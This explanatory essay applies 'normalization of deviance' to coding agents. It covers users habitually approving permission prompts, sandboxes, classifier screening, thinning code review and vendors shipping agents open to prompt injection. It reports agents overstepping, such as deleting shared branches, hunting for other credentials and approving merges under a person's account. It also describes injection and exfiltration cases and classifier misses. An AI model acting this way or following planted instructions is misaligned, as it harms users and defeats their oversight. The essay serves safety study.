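After an accident, anyone can pick out a series of small steps that led to it. The Columbia investigators heard from David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, about this problem of hindsight bias. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full evidence for normalization exists only after the failure that normalization is supposed to predict.

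The five questions partly answer this objection because people can ask them before anything has gone wrong. Linda Ham criticized the case for flying with foam losses while Columbia was still in orbit. Feynman criticized the certification of engines that had not caused an accident, but he did not claim to know that they would. He wrote that the argument that cracked blades were only a maintenance problem "may in fact be true." Poor answers to the questions show that people have poor reasons for their confidence, but not how likely an accident is.

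A harder objection for coding agents is that a new technology has no settled standard to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues argue that industry practice then becomes the baseline, so conduct that would look deviant beside a mature standard becomes the standard. This may well happen, but a critic could use the same argument to call almost any practice deviant by comparing it with a standard that doesn't exist yet, and no evidence could count against the charge.

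It is fairer to judge people against a standard they had adopted themselves. A team departs from its own standard if it used to review all its code and restrict programs' access to secrets, but drops those habits for an agent. So does a team that sets a rule in the first month and has forgotten it by the twelfth. A vendor's default setting is weaker evidence of a standard, because the vendor may have chosen it to avoid blame and may change it in the next version. Where no earlier standard exists, "deviance" is the wrong word, but it is still reasonable to ask whether anyone understands how the tool fails and whether the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it.

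Relaxing a rule may be what a sensible group should do as it learns. The first rules for a new tool are guesses, and some will be too strict. The Shuttle's engines became more reliable with experience. Of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 came in the first half and three in the second. During that time, engineers studied each fault on special test rigs and fixed what they could.

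In his discussion of turbine blades, Feynman notes that aviation regulators were considering relaxing their rule that any crack is a failure, since an engine can run for some time between the first crack and a break. They would allow this only with careful analysis, using established models within a known range of experience and thoroughly tested materials. NASA relaxed the same rule for an engine that met none of those conditions. Both changes would have let engines fly longer with cracks, but the regulators would have known why it was safe.

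Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial test for AI companies based on whether they change their safety policies in response to new safety information or to competitors' moves. A software team can ask a similar question about its own decisions. Suppose its log shows 4,000 permission prompts and six refusals, all involving files outside the project. If the team builds a sandbox that blocks those files and then turns off the prompts, it has learned something about how the agent fails. Another team might turn off its prompts after 4,000 uneventful approvals without looking at the log. It could be just as safe, but it wouldn't know which new task or model should make it turn them back on.

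## Letting the agent act without asking

For its first year and a half, Claude Code could by default read a project's files and run a few harmless commands without asking. Most other operations needed the user's explicit approval, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two cases in which a user could have refused a harmful command by reading it before it ran. In the first, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project. The agent issued a command to delete them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. In the second, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials instead of asking for help.

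Some users do refuse. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee recalled an agent asking to delete the C drive, the main disk of a Windows computer, but also found reading the agent's requests exhausting. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

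With automatic approval, the agent doesn't stop for permission at every command, so a developer can describe a task and do something else. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work before the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted is still only about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

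### Willison's account

Simon Willison described this trade-off on 31 December 2025. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the option that turns off the prompts is called "--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox", but users can type "--yolo" instead, which leaves out the warning. Willison wrote that he works in this mode "all the time", and that the problem is that he has not had an accident so far.

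He also used Claude Code on Anthropic's remote machines almost every day, so automatic approval may have been much less risky for some of his work than for the rest.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's February study used data from interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those few months was using the tool several times a day, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of people who became heavy users.

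In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The company had reported 93 percent in March. A quarter of interactive sessions now started with the prompts switched off.

Many other users had kept the prompts but made exceptions. By June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43 percent had rules such as allowing anything run through Python, a programming language. Such a rule is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

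These rules fit Vaughan's strict sense of normalization of deviance more closely than Willison's open admission does. A developer tired of approving Python commands tells the agent not to ask about them again. The exception stays in her settings and becomes the starting point for her next session. She can truthfully say that her permission prompts are on, although the agent could now do most kinds of damage without triggering one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices widen an agent's permissions without the user noticing.

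Users who approve 97 percent of permission prompts may still be reading them. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action, a developer who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9 percent, almost the same as someone who approves everything unread. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting a task, so they can evidently pay attention. But people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, which is a less common reason to refuse a command that lists a folder.

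Researchers can test whether people read prompts by planting one they know is dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

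The testers had none of their own files at risk, so developers at their own computers would probably do better than 13.6 percent. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing the prompts. The fall during a session is harder to dismiss, since the testers had no more to lose at the start than at the end. But careless testers may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, because they clicked faster.

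Independent surveys also suggest that many prompts go unread. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) kept 203 of 583 survey submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and otherwise suspect ones. Of these developers, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36 percent for using the internet or outside tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to often approve some kind of action without close review as the others were (61 percent versus 67 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

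In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true figure may be higher, because people may not notice that they have become less careful. Neither survey used a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

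### Why people stop reading

Computer users have long ignored security messages. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that people pay less attention to a warning each time it is repeated. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which Android users paid little attention to permission requests and did not understand them well.

Permission prompts from a coding agent are especially easy to get used to. They come up dozens of times, they look much the same whether the command lists a folder or erases it, and approving one almost never causes harm. A developer soon learns, correctly, that the next one will probably be harmless too, and approving it becomes a routine part of running the command.

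Reading prompts more carefully would not always help. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in an analysis of 290 reports of agents harming users' files. It found that the prompt gave the user too little information in 31 reports, and that the user had turned on automatic approval in 80, or about 28 percent. That share doesn't show that automatic approval makes harm more likely. If about a quarter of all work happens with the prompts off, as Anthropic's figures suggest for Claude Code, a similar share of accidents would happen that way even if the setting made no difference.

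A developer who notices that she approves every permission prompt may reasonably conclude that the prompts no longer protect her. If she then moves the agent into a sandbox, she replaces a check that had stopped working with one that doesn't depend on her attention.

### Watching instead of approving

In its February study, Anthropic gave a more favourable explanation of why experienced users turn off the prompts. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had changed how they supervise the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something went wrong.

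Watching an agent work and intervening when necessary may well be a better way to supervise it than approving each command. Someone approving commands one at a time can miss that 20 harmless commands are building the wrong thing, which an observer following the whole task might notice. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69 percent of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 percent said they watched the output and intervened.

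But the rise from 5 to 9 percent does not prove that experienced users watch more closely. Someone who interrupts once every 20 minutes will interrupt 5 percent of one-minute turns and 10 percent of two-minute turns. If experienced users give the agent longer tasks, their rate per turn will rise even if they watch no more closely. New users also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the rise could also come from experienced users attempting harder tasks, or from default settings that steer beginners towards approving each step.

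People say they interrupt agents more over the quality of the work than over safety. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32 percent, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17 percent. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five reasons the company listed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Some destructive actions, such as deletions, can also finish before anyone has time to interrupt them.

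Wu and colleagues tested whether developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with other precautions. They compared freedom in 11 kinds of work with the use of various safeguards and found no significant link in any of 110 comparisons. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more freedom also approved more actions without close review. Only 20 percent of the sample logged or audited what their agents did. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, described monitoring as fallible because it relies on technically skilled people paying attention and gets harder when several agents run at once.

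Monitoring therefore seems to help keep an agent on the right task, but there is little evidence that it protects against a single destructive command.

An experiment could compare the two kinds of supervision more directly. With developers' consent, researchers could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the developers' ordinary work. Some developers would approve every step, while others would let the agent run and watch it. If the developers who watched stopped more of the commands before they took effect, monitoring would be the better check. If they stopped few, and fewer as they gained experience, their growing use of automatic approval would look more like lost vigilance.

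Vendors could use records they already have to measure how many seconds pass between a prompt and its approval, and to count interruptions per minute of work instead of per turn. They could also check whether people interrupt before or after the damage, and whether a close call makes them change their settings.

### Sandboxes, remote machines and automatic screening

Developers can have some protection without reading every permission prompt. Claude Code's built-in sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project's folder, but blocks internet access by default. The operating system enforces these limits whatever command the model produces. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do little damage.

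Running the agent on a remote, disposable machine separates it completely from the developer's computer. The agent works on a copy of the project, and the machine's contents disappear when the session ends, but the agent cannot use files and programs that exist only on the developer's computer.

Sandboxes and remote machines work best when the agent never receives valuable credentials. In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's defences tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that its model-based defences had little to detect, because the request came from the user. Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the theft, as would a sandbox without access to the credentials.

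Even a sandbox that works as designed can leak data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a sandbox that allowed connections to Anthropic's service because the agent needed them to function. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make the agent use that connection to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Willison (2026) complained that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, though he praised Anthropic for explaining its sandbox.

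Automatic screening uses another model to review actions instead of the user. In Claude Code's "auto mode", which Anthropic released in March 2026, the agent can read files and edit the project without review. Most other actions go through a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one decides whether to block them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to check with the user.

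In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own employees' agents. It also let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Sometimes it relied on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session, treating one exception as a precedent much as NASA's reviewers did.

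In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team subscriptions. It had run the classifier on the same dangerous commands it showed to the 1,053 testers, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of them. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and allowed only six that a tester rejected. Anthropic was comparing the classifier with an average user clicking through prompts, which is a sensible way to find out whether the change makes current users safer. But in March, it had written that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully read every action. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

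The change therefore lowered the official standard to match what users were already doing, as often happens when deviance is normalized. But unlike NASA's managers with the foam, Anthropic tested the old check and its replacement against the same danger and published how often each failed. The evidence would be stronger if someone with no commercial interest in the result repeated the test.

### The same setting on two machines

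Automatic approval is less risky in a sandbox like the online shop's, with invented customer data and no passwords, than on a developer's own laptop, where she is logged in to her company's cloud account and customer database. In the survey of developers by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent was in a controlled or isolated environment.

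The first developer and her team can lose little more than an afternoon's work. She needs to know that the sandbox will contain the agent, but her decision does not depend on the agent behaving well, so she does not need a long clean record or a full understanding of how the model fails.

The five questions are harder to answer well on the laptop. If the second developer feels safe because hundreds of sessions have gone well, she is relying on the absence of harm so far. She may not have decided what, short of an accident, would make her turn the prompts back on. Her company's customers could lose their data, and probably nobody asked them whether they accept that risk.

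A developer could still have good reasons to give an agent access to a real database. Her task might need real data, and she might limit the damage by keeping backups and using an account that can read the database but not change it. Read-only access would not stop the agent from leaking what it reads, however.

The question about baselines applies to organizations too. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access had since become routine. The company says better safeguards have made failure less likely, and it describes in detail how it limits the possible damage. It also says that not deploying agents means giving up more as they become more capable. That is a legitimate consideration, but it is also a form of production pressure that would push the company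 to grant more access whether or not the safeguards were good enough.

### Someone who knows the danger

Willison answers some of the five questions well. He still compares his practice with the original default, can explain what might go wrong, and knows he is making an exception. But he doesn't set a limit on the risk or say what would make him turn the prompts back on. So his account falls short of a reasoned acceptance of risk, at least for work on his own computer.

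He does not believe what he does is safe, so he has not normalized the danger in Vaughan's strict sense. The popular sense does not fit him either, because it requires that his concern has faded, and he was worried enough to warn his readers.

Knowing about the danger does not seem to make developers more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve. This does not mean that learning about an incident makes developers careless, since those who follow the subject closely may also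 be more confident that they can handle the danger.

A person can still believe that a practice is dangerous while treating it as routine. That belief reduces the risk only if it leads to a precaution, such as moving the agent to a machine with no stored passwords.

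## Merging code that nobody has read

Simon Willison has relaxed code review as well as permission prompts. In his May 2026 post *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, he writes that as coding agents have become more reliable, he has stopped reviewing every line they write, even in production software.

Willison had earlier distinguished firmly between professional work and "vibe coding", which means asking an agent for a program and using the result without looking at the code. He thought vibe coding was fine for a personal tool whose bugs could hurt only its owner, but "grossly irresponsible" for software that handles other people's information. The two have now begun to blur in his own work, which upsets him.

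His example is a small piece of web software that runs a database query and returns the results. He is confident that Claude Code will write it correctly, with tests and documentation, so he doesn't read the code. He feels guilty about this and wonders whether using the code is responsible. He sees "an element of the normalization of deviance" here, because each time the model gets something right unsupervised, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

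### The trusted team

Willison reassures himself by remembering his time as an engineering manager in larger organizations. If another team gave him an image-resizing service, he would read its documentation, resize a few images and start building on it. He would read its code only if something went wrong. He now treats agents in much the same way, but this makes him uncomfortable because Claude Code, unlike a team, has no professional reputation.

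A team's reputation is partly a record of past work, which other people can use to judge what to expect. An agent has a record too, although it may not apply to the next model or to an unfamiliar task. But a team can also lose its reputation, so its members have a reason to be careful when nobody is checking. The agent has no such reason, and although its vendor does, the vendor is unlikely to lose much over one customer's faulty database query.

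A bigger weakness in the comparison is that perhaps nobody has read the agent's code. Somebody on the image team had presumably read the image code, so Willison was relying on someone else having read it. When he merges an agent's code unread, whoever has to repair it later must start by working out what it does.

Waiting for problems to appear also works better for some faults than for others. A badly resized picture looks wrong. But suppose an agent writes an order page for the online shop that shows an order's details to anyone who types in its number. Customers still see the right orders, and the tests pass unless somebody wrote one to check whether a stranger can open another person's order.

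Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said that they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and reviewers wanted a person to be clearly accountable for the AI-written ones. A recorded approval does not guarantee that accountability. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a start-up that required someone other than the author to approve each merge. In two weeks of October 2026, all 263 merges into its main code, excluding routine bot updates, met this rule. For 71 of them, the only approval came from a coding agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. He had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which.

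### Developers who read every change

Willison's earlier standard was common. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues report a study, run between August and October 2025, of developers with at least three years of professional experience. They watched 13 developers use agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers chose, and interviewed them afterwards. They also surveyed 99 others they found through GitHub, a code-sharing website.

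Nine of the 13 developers, all working in areas they knew well, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three were doing unfamiliar work and did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and checked what the program did. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software. The remaining developer wrote his own code and used the agent to explain the existing program.

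The developers also kept the agent's tasks small, typically asking for one or two steps at a time even if the plan had about 70. Survey respondents said they modified the agent's code about half the time. Among those who mentioned whether agents could produce finished code without correction or checking, 23 thought agents could not and five thought they could.

Developers probably read more carefully when a researcher is watching, and the survey relied on self-reports. Only 6 percent of those invited responded. But the researchers had deliberately approached people likely to be enthusiastic about AI, which makes the number who were cautious striking. A single session cannot show whether the caution lasts. The study does help answer the objection that a new technology has no settled standard to deviate from, because by autumn 2025 many experienced developers had a standard for their own work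 and could describe it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

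In early 2025 the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, 2.09 times as many, and about 90 percent of all pull requests were labeled as written by AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed over the same months. By their preferred estimate, AI use multiplied output by about 1.5, and company-wide changes accounted for the rest of the increase.

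The company as a whole produced about three times as many pull requests, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled, and the way they reviewed code changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

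About half of all pull requests got a human approval without a comment, both before and after. Someone who approves silently may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have read none of it. So even under the old practice, a second person did not comment on every change. Human comments, which are evidence of reading, then appeared on a smaller share of pull requests. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, however many arrived.

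AI-labelled pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than unlabelled ones opened by the same developers in the same month. Human review became less common across all pull requests, including those people still wrote by hand. Careful review did not get faster either. Among merged pull requests that drew a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge and at least 73 in 2026. According to He and colleagues, the company kept up by routing work around human review.

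These findings do not contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who finished their fieldwork before the steepest rise in AI-written code at the company. They watched developers check their own agents' work, whereas the company's records show only whether a second person reviewed the code. An engineer there may have read every line before opening the pull request without it being recorded.

### What flat revert rates can show

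The company's merge and revert rates barely changed. A revert cancels an earlier change, usually because that change broke something. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality, since it would stay high even if reviewers approved everything. The revert rate is more informative because it depends on what happens after the merge.

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They would have risen if lighter review had let in many more changes that broke the product. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written code soon afterwards. Within a week, developers were more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-labelled pull request than after another one, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin. They seem to have been doing more work of all kinds, not just more repairs. The researchers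 reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

A steady revert rate is much weaker evidence that the remaining review was good enough. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20 because something visibly breaks. Its reviewers also catch five changes a month that contain a hidden security hole. If they stop reading the code, those five changes get merged too, and the team still reverts 20. A revert rate counts only the faults that somebody notices, and people notice fewer hidden faults when fewer of them read the code.

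The revert rate can also stay flat while the number of reverts grows. At the company, the researchers estimated that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times as pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. Engineers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

A flat rate also has more reassuring explanations. The AI reviewers may catch as much as people did, or the silent approvals may never have caught much, in which case the company lost little by dropping some of them.

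*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' security patches often repeated a few known weaknesses, such as injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as a command. Reviewers often missed these weaknesses while rejecting other patches over minor issues, and projects merged many of the flawed patches. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines how such flaws spread. An agent reads the surrounding code for guidance, so it can copy an existing vulnerability into new code, where the next agent may copy it again. Nobody would revert these changes until someone discovered the flaw.

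### Whether reviewers become less careful

The company's figures could result from either overloaded reviewers or complacent ones. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for complacency by comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second. It covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub during about seven months of 2025.

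Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews of agent-written pull requests, and reviewers wrote fewer comments on particular lines of code. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over that period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the changes, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more of their work but inspected it just as closely.

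That inference is shaky because even a reviewer who reads every line will write fewer comments and approve more often if the code improves. The agents' makers did update them during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Their study is still the closest there is to direct evidence of drift among reviewers.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in its GitHub sample had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14 percent. Developers seem to have begun reviewing agents' work about as often as people's. But the researchers warn that the comparison depends on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer. If so, agents'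 work gets more independent review than people's work does, and if not, it gets less.

Both trends could be real, with more pull requests getting a reviewer and each reviewer looking less closely.

Figures on unreviewed agent code need to be compared with those for human code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61 percent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests received no review. But in projects that had both kinds, people took part in reviewing about 30 percent of agents' pull requests and 31 percent of human ones, calculated from the paper's published counts. The reviewers' comments differed more. About a quarter of the comments people wrote on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2 percent of those on human work.

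The result also depends on which projects are studied. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 79 percent of agents' pull requests in one collection were merged without any outside comment or review, but only 49 percent in another. Some of these pull requests may come from one-person projects, which had no second reader. When people do discuss AI-generated code, they may discuss it at greater length. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

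A team could test its reviewers more directly by planting known faults in some pull requests and removing them before release. Anthropic did something similar when it planted dangerous commands among permission prompts. If reviewers caught eight of ten faults in January and four of ten in December, the team would know that its review had become less effective, even if its revert rate had not changed.

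### How workarounds hide the difficulty

Managers who look only at merged pull requests and revert rates may conclude that all is well. In *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (2026), John Allspaw of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs explains how these measures could mislead them. He applies a pattern that the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker observed when organizations introduce powerful but opaque technology into demanding work.

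In this pattern, a new tool gives people new abilities, and others begin to expect more of them. The tool also creates difficulties that its designers did not foresee. Its users find workarounds to meet the higher expectations. The workarounds hide the difficulties, so from a distance the work appears to run smoothly. Eventually something happens that the workarounds do not cover, and people looking back call it human error.

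Allspaw imagines how this might happen with AI-written code. Developers discover that the agent writes plausible but wrong error handling and sometimes refers to software packages that don't exist. They make private rules, such as never trusting it to change login code, and add warnings to their own instructions for the agent. Nobody gives them time for this, and the rules aren't in any company document. Their managers meanwhile come to expect the higher output. As the volume of code grows, the developers start to skim it instead of reviewing it properly. One day a malicious package with a name much like a real one gets through, and the verdict is that "the developer should have caught that in code review."

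This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy. But NASA's booster engineers long believed the damage was acceptable, whereas Allspaw's developers know the agent's code is unreliable. Their extra work allows people further from the code to believe it is reliable. If the developer with the best private rules leaves, the team loses that protection, but its output figures don't change.

Allspaw says he constructed these cases to see whether the pattern could plausibly fit, so they illustrate his account but are not evidence for it. The company whose merged pull requests doubled does support part of it, because that count did not reflect the decline in human review. Nobody has reported what workarounds the company's developers used.

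Practitioners also describe a slower harm. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory from what people said about reviewing AI-written code in a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. In that theory, polished code makes reviewers less careful, and shallow reviews leave the team understanding its own software less well, which makes its members worse at reviewing the next change. The researchers present these as claims to test. If the claims are right, a company could have good figures for months while losing the knowledge it needs to find its mistakes.

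### Targets and token counts

Employers are adding to the pressure. As He and colleagues note, the e-commerce company Shopify made using AI effectively "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. The company that He and colleagues studied set a target based on the number of merged pull requests. An engineer who spends an afternoon carefully reading a colleague's code adds nothing to her own total and may delay her colleague's merge.

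Judging developers by token counts would reward even less of the work. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes, and vendors often charge by the token. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Such figures measure how much someone used the agent, so a developer who generated code all day would score better than one who spent half the day checking it. They are still tempting to use in performance reviews because they are easy to collect for each employee.

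Whether the company's target caused the thinner review is less clear. Output changed little when the executive announced the target and rose as individual developers took up AI, so reviewers might have faced about as much work without it. Developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The target may have mattered more by directing managers' attention to the number of merges and away from the quality of review.

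### Willison and the company on the five questions

Much as with automatic approval, Willison remembers the original standard and why it existed, but he doesn't say what would make him go back to reading every line. "Deviance" fits better here because the standard was his own rather than a vendor's default. He relaxed it because he believes agents reliably get certain simple jobs right, a judgment based mostly on past results.

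He and colleagues studied records and did not interview the company's engineers, so what the engineers believed is unknown. An engineer who joined in April 2026 would have found that nearly a third of pull requests had no human reviewer, and might have assumed the company had always worked this way. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Somebody presumably chose to do this, perhaps after working out which changes were low-risk. The decline in written comments looks more like the result of many busy people each doing a little less.

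He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside their targets for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes may be merged without a human reader, and tracking the code that people no longer review. A company that did this could add a reversal condition, such as slowing its merges whenever the share of them with written comments fell below a set level. It would then be accepting risk up to a stated limit, much as it would with an error budget.

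Consent is the hardest question for both. Willison raised it when he distinguished tools that can hurt only their owner from software that holds other people's information. The company sells a platform that businesses use to support their customers, so a hidden flaw could harm people who have never heard of the company. Even before agents wrote code, software buyers rarely knew how carefully anyone had read it, and they still rely on the seller's reputation, which the seller can still lose.

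## Coding agents sold with a known weakness to hidden instructions

Before a developer chooses to turn off permission prompts or merge code unread, a vendor has already chosen to sell an agent that strangers may be able to direct through text it reads. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who finds and reports such weaknesses, criticized the vendors' choice in "The Normalization of Deviance in AI", an essay of 4 December 2025. The essay brought Vaughan's term into wide use for AI agents. Willison (2025) recommended it to his readers six days later in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*.

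### Rehberger's argument

Rehberger treats a language model's output as untrustworthy because the model will not always follow its instructions, especially if an attacker has planted text for it to read. Software should therefore apply security checks to the output before acting on it. For example, if an agent tries to send a file to an unknown address, a separate rule that the model cannot alter should block the transfer.

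Vendors let the output trigger consequential actions anyway. Rehberger describes this as a gradual change. Because these actions usually go well, vendors become less careful or drop human oversight altogether, and shortcuts meant to be temporary become the baseline. Eventually, he writes, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

Researchers had demonstrated many successful attacks. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) listed 17 products and services in which hidden instructions could extract private data, including some from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. But nobody had yet seen a criminal use such an attack to do serious economic harm. The demonstrations are more like the O-rings that came back burned from Shuttle flights, because they showed how a disaster could happen but did not cause one.

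Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. The agents remained vulnerable to hidden instructions, just as foam kept falling from the Shuttle's tank after NASA repaired the tiles. But the vendors' fixes did more than NASA's repairs, because they prevented the same theft from happening again.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction where the agent will read it, and the agent may then collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

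Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft. An agent with no access to private data gives the attacker nothing to steal. If no outsider's text reaches the agent, the attacker cannot instruct it. An agent that cannot send anything out may still follow the attacker's instructions and collect passwords, but the attacker never receives them.

Coding agents easily acquire all three. GitHub offered a connector that let agents work with projects on its site. An agent using it could read public problem reports, which anyone can file. It could also open the user's private projects and create pull requests that exposed what it had found there.

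Willison thinks the route for sending data out is usually the easiest of the three to cut, but vendors often miss part of it because almost any request to a website can carry data. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2026), a collection from his blog, describes how Anthropic restricted the web addresses its Claude chat assistant could open, but still let it follow links on pages it had already visited. A researcher used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then stopped the assistant from following them.

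The trifecta also covers only data theft. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, advises giving an agent no more than two of three properties: untrustworthy input, access to private data or systems, and the power to change things or communicate outside. In a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (posting as simonw, 2025) objected that untrustworthy input and the power to change things are dangerous together even without private data. A coding agent without access to private data could still follow a hidden instruction to delete a project or add a flaw to its code.

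### Why there is no simple fix

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a website becomes part of a command to its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database which part is the command and which is only data, so that the database keeps them separate. In a podcast interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *An AI state of the union* (2026), Willison said that no such method works for language models.

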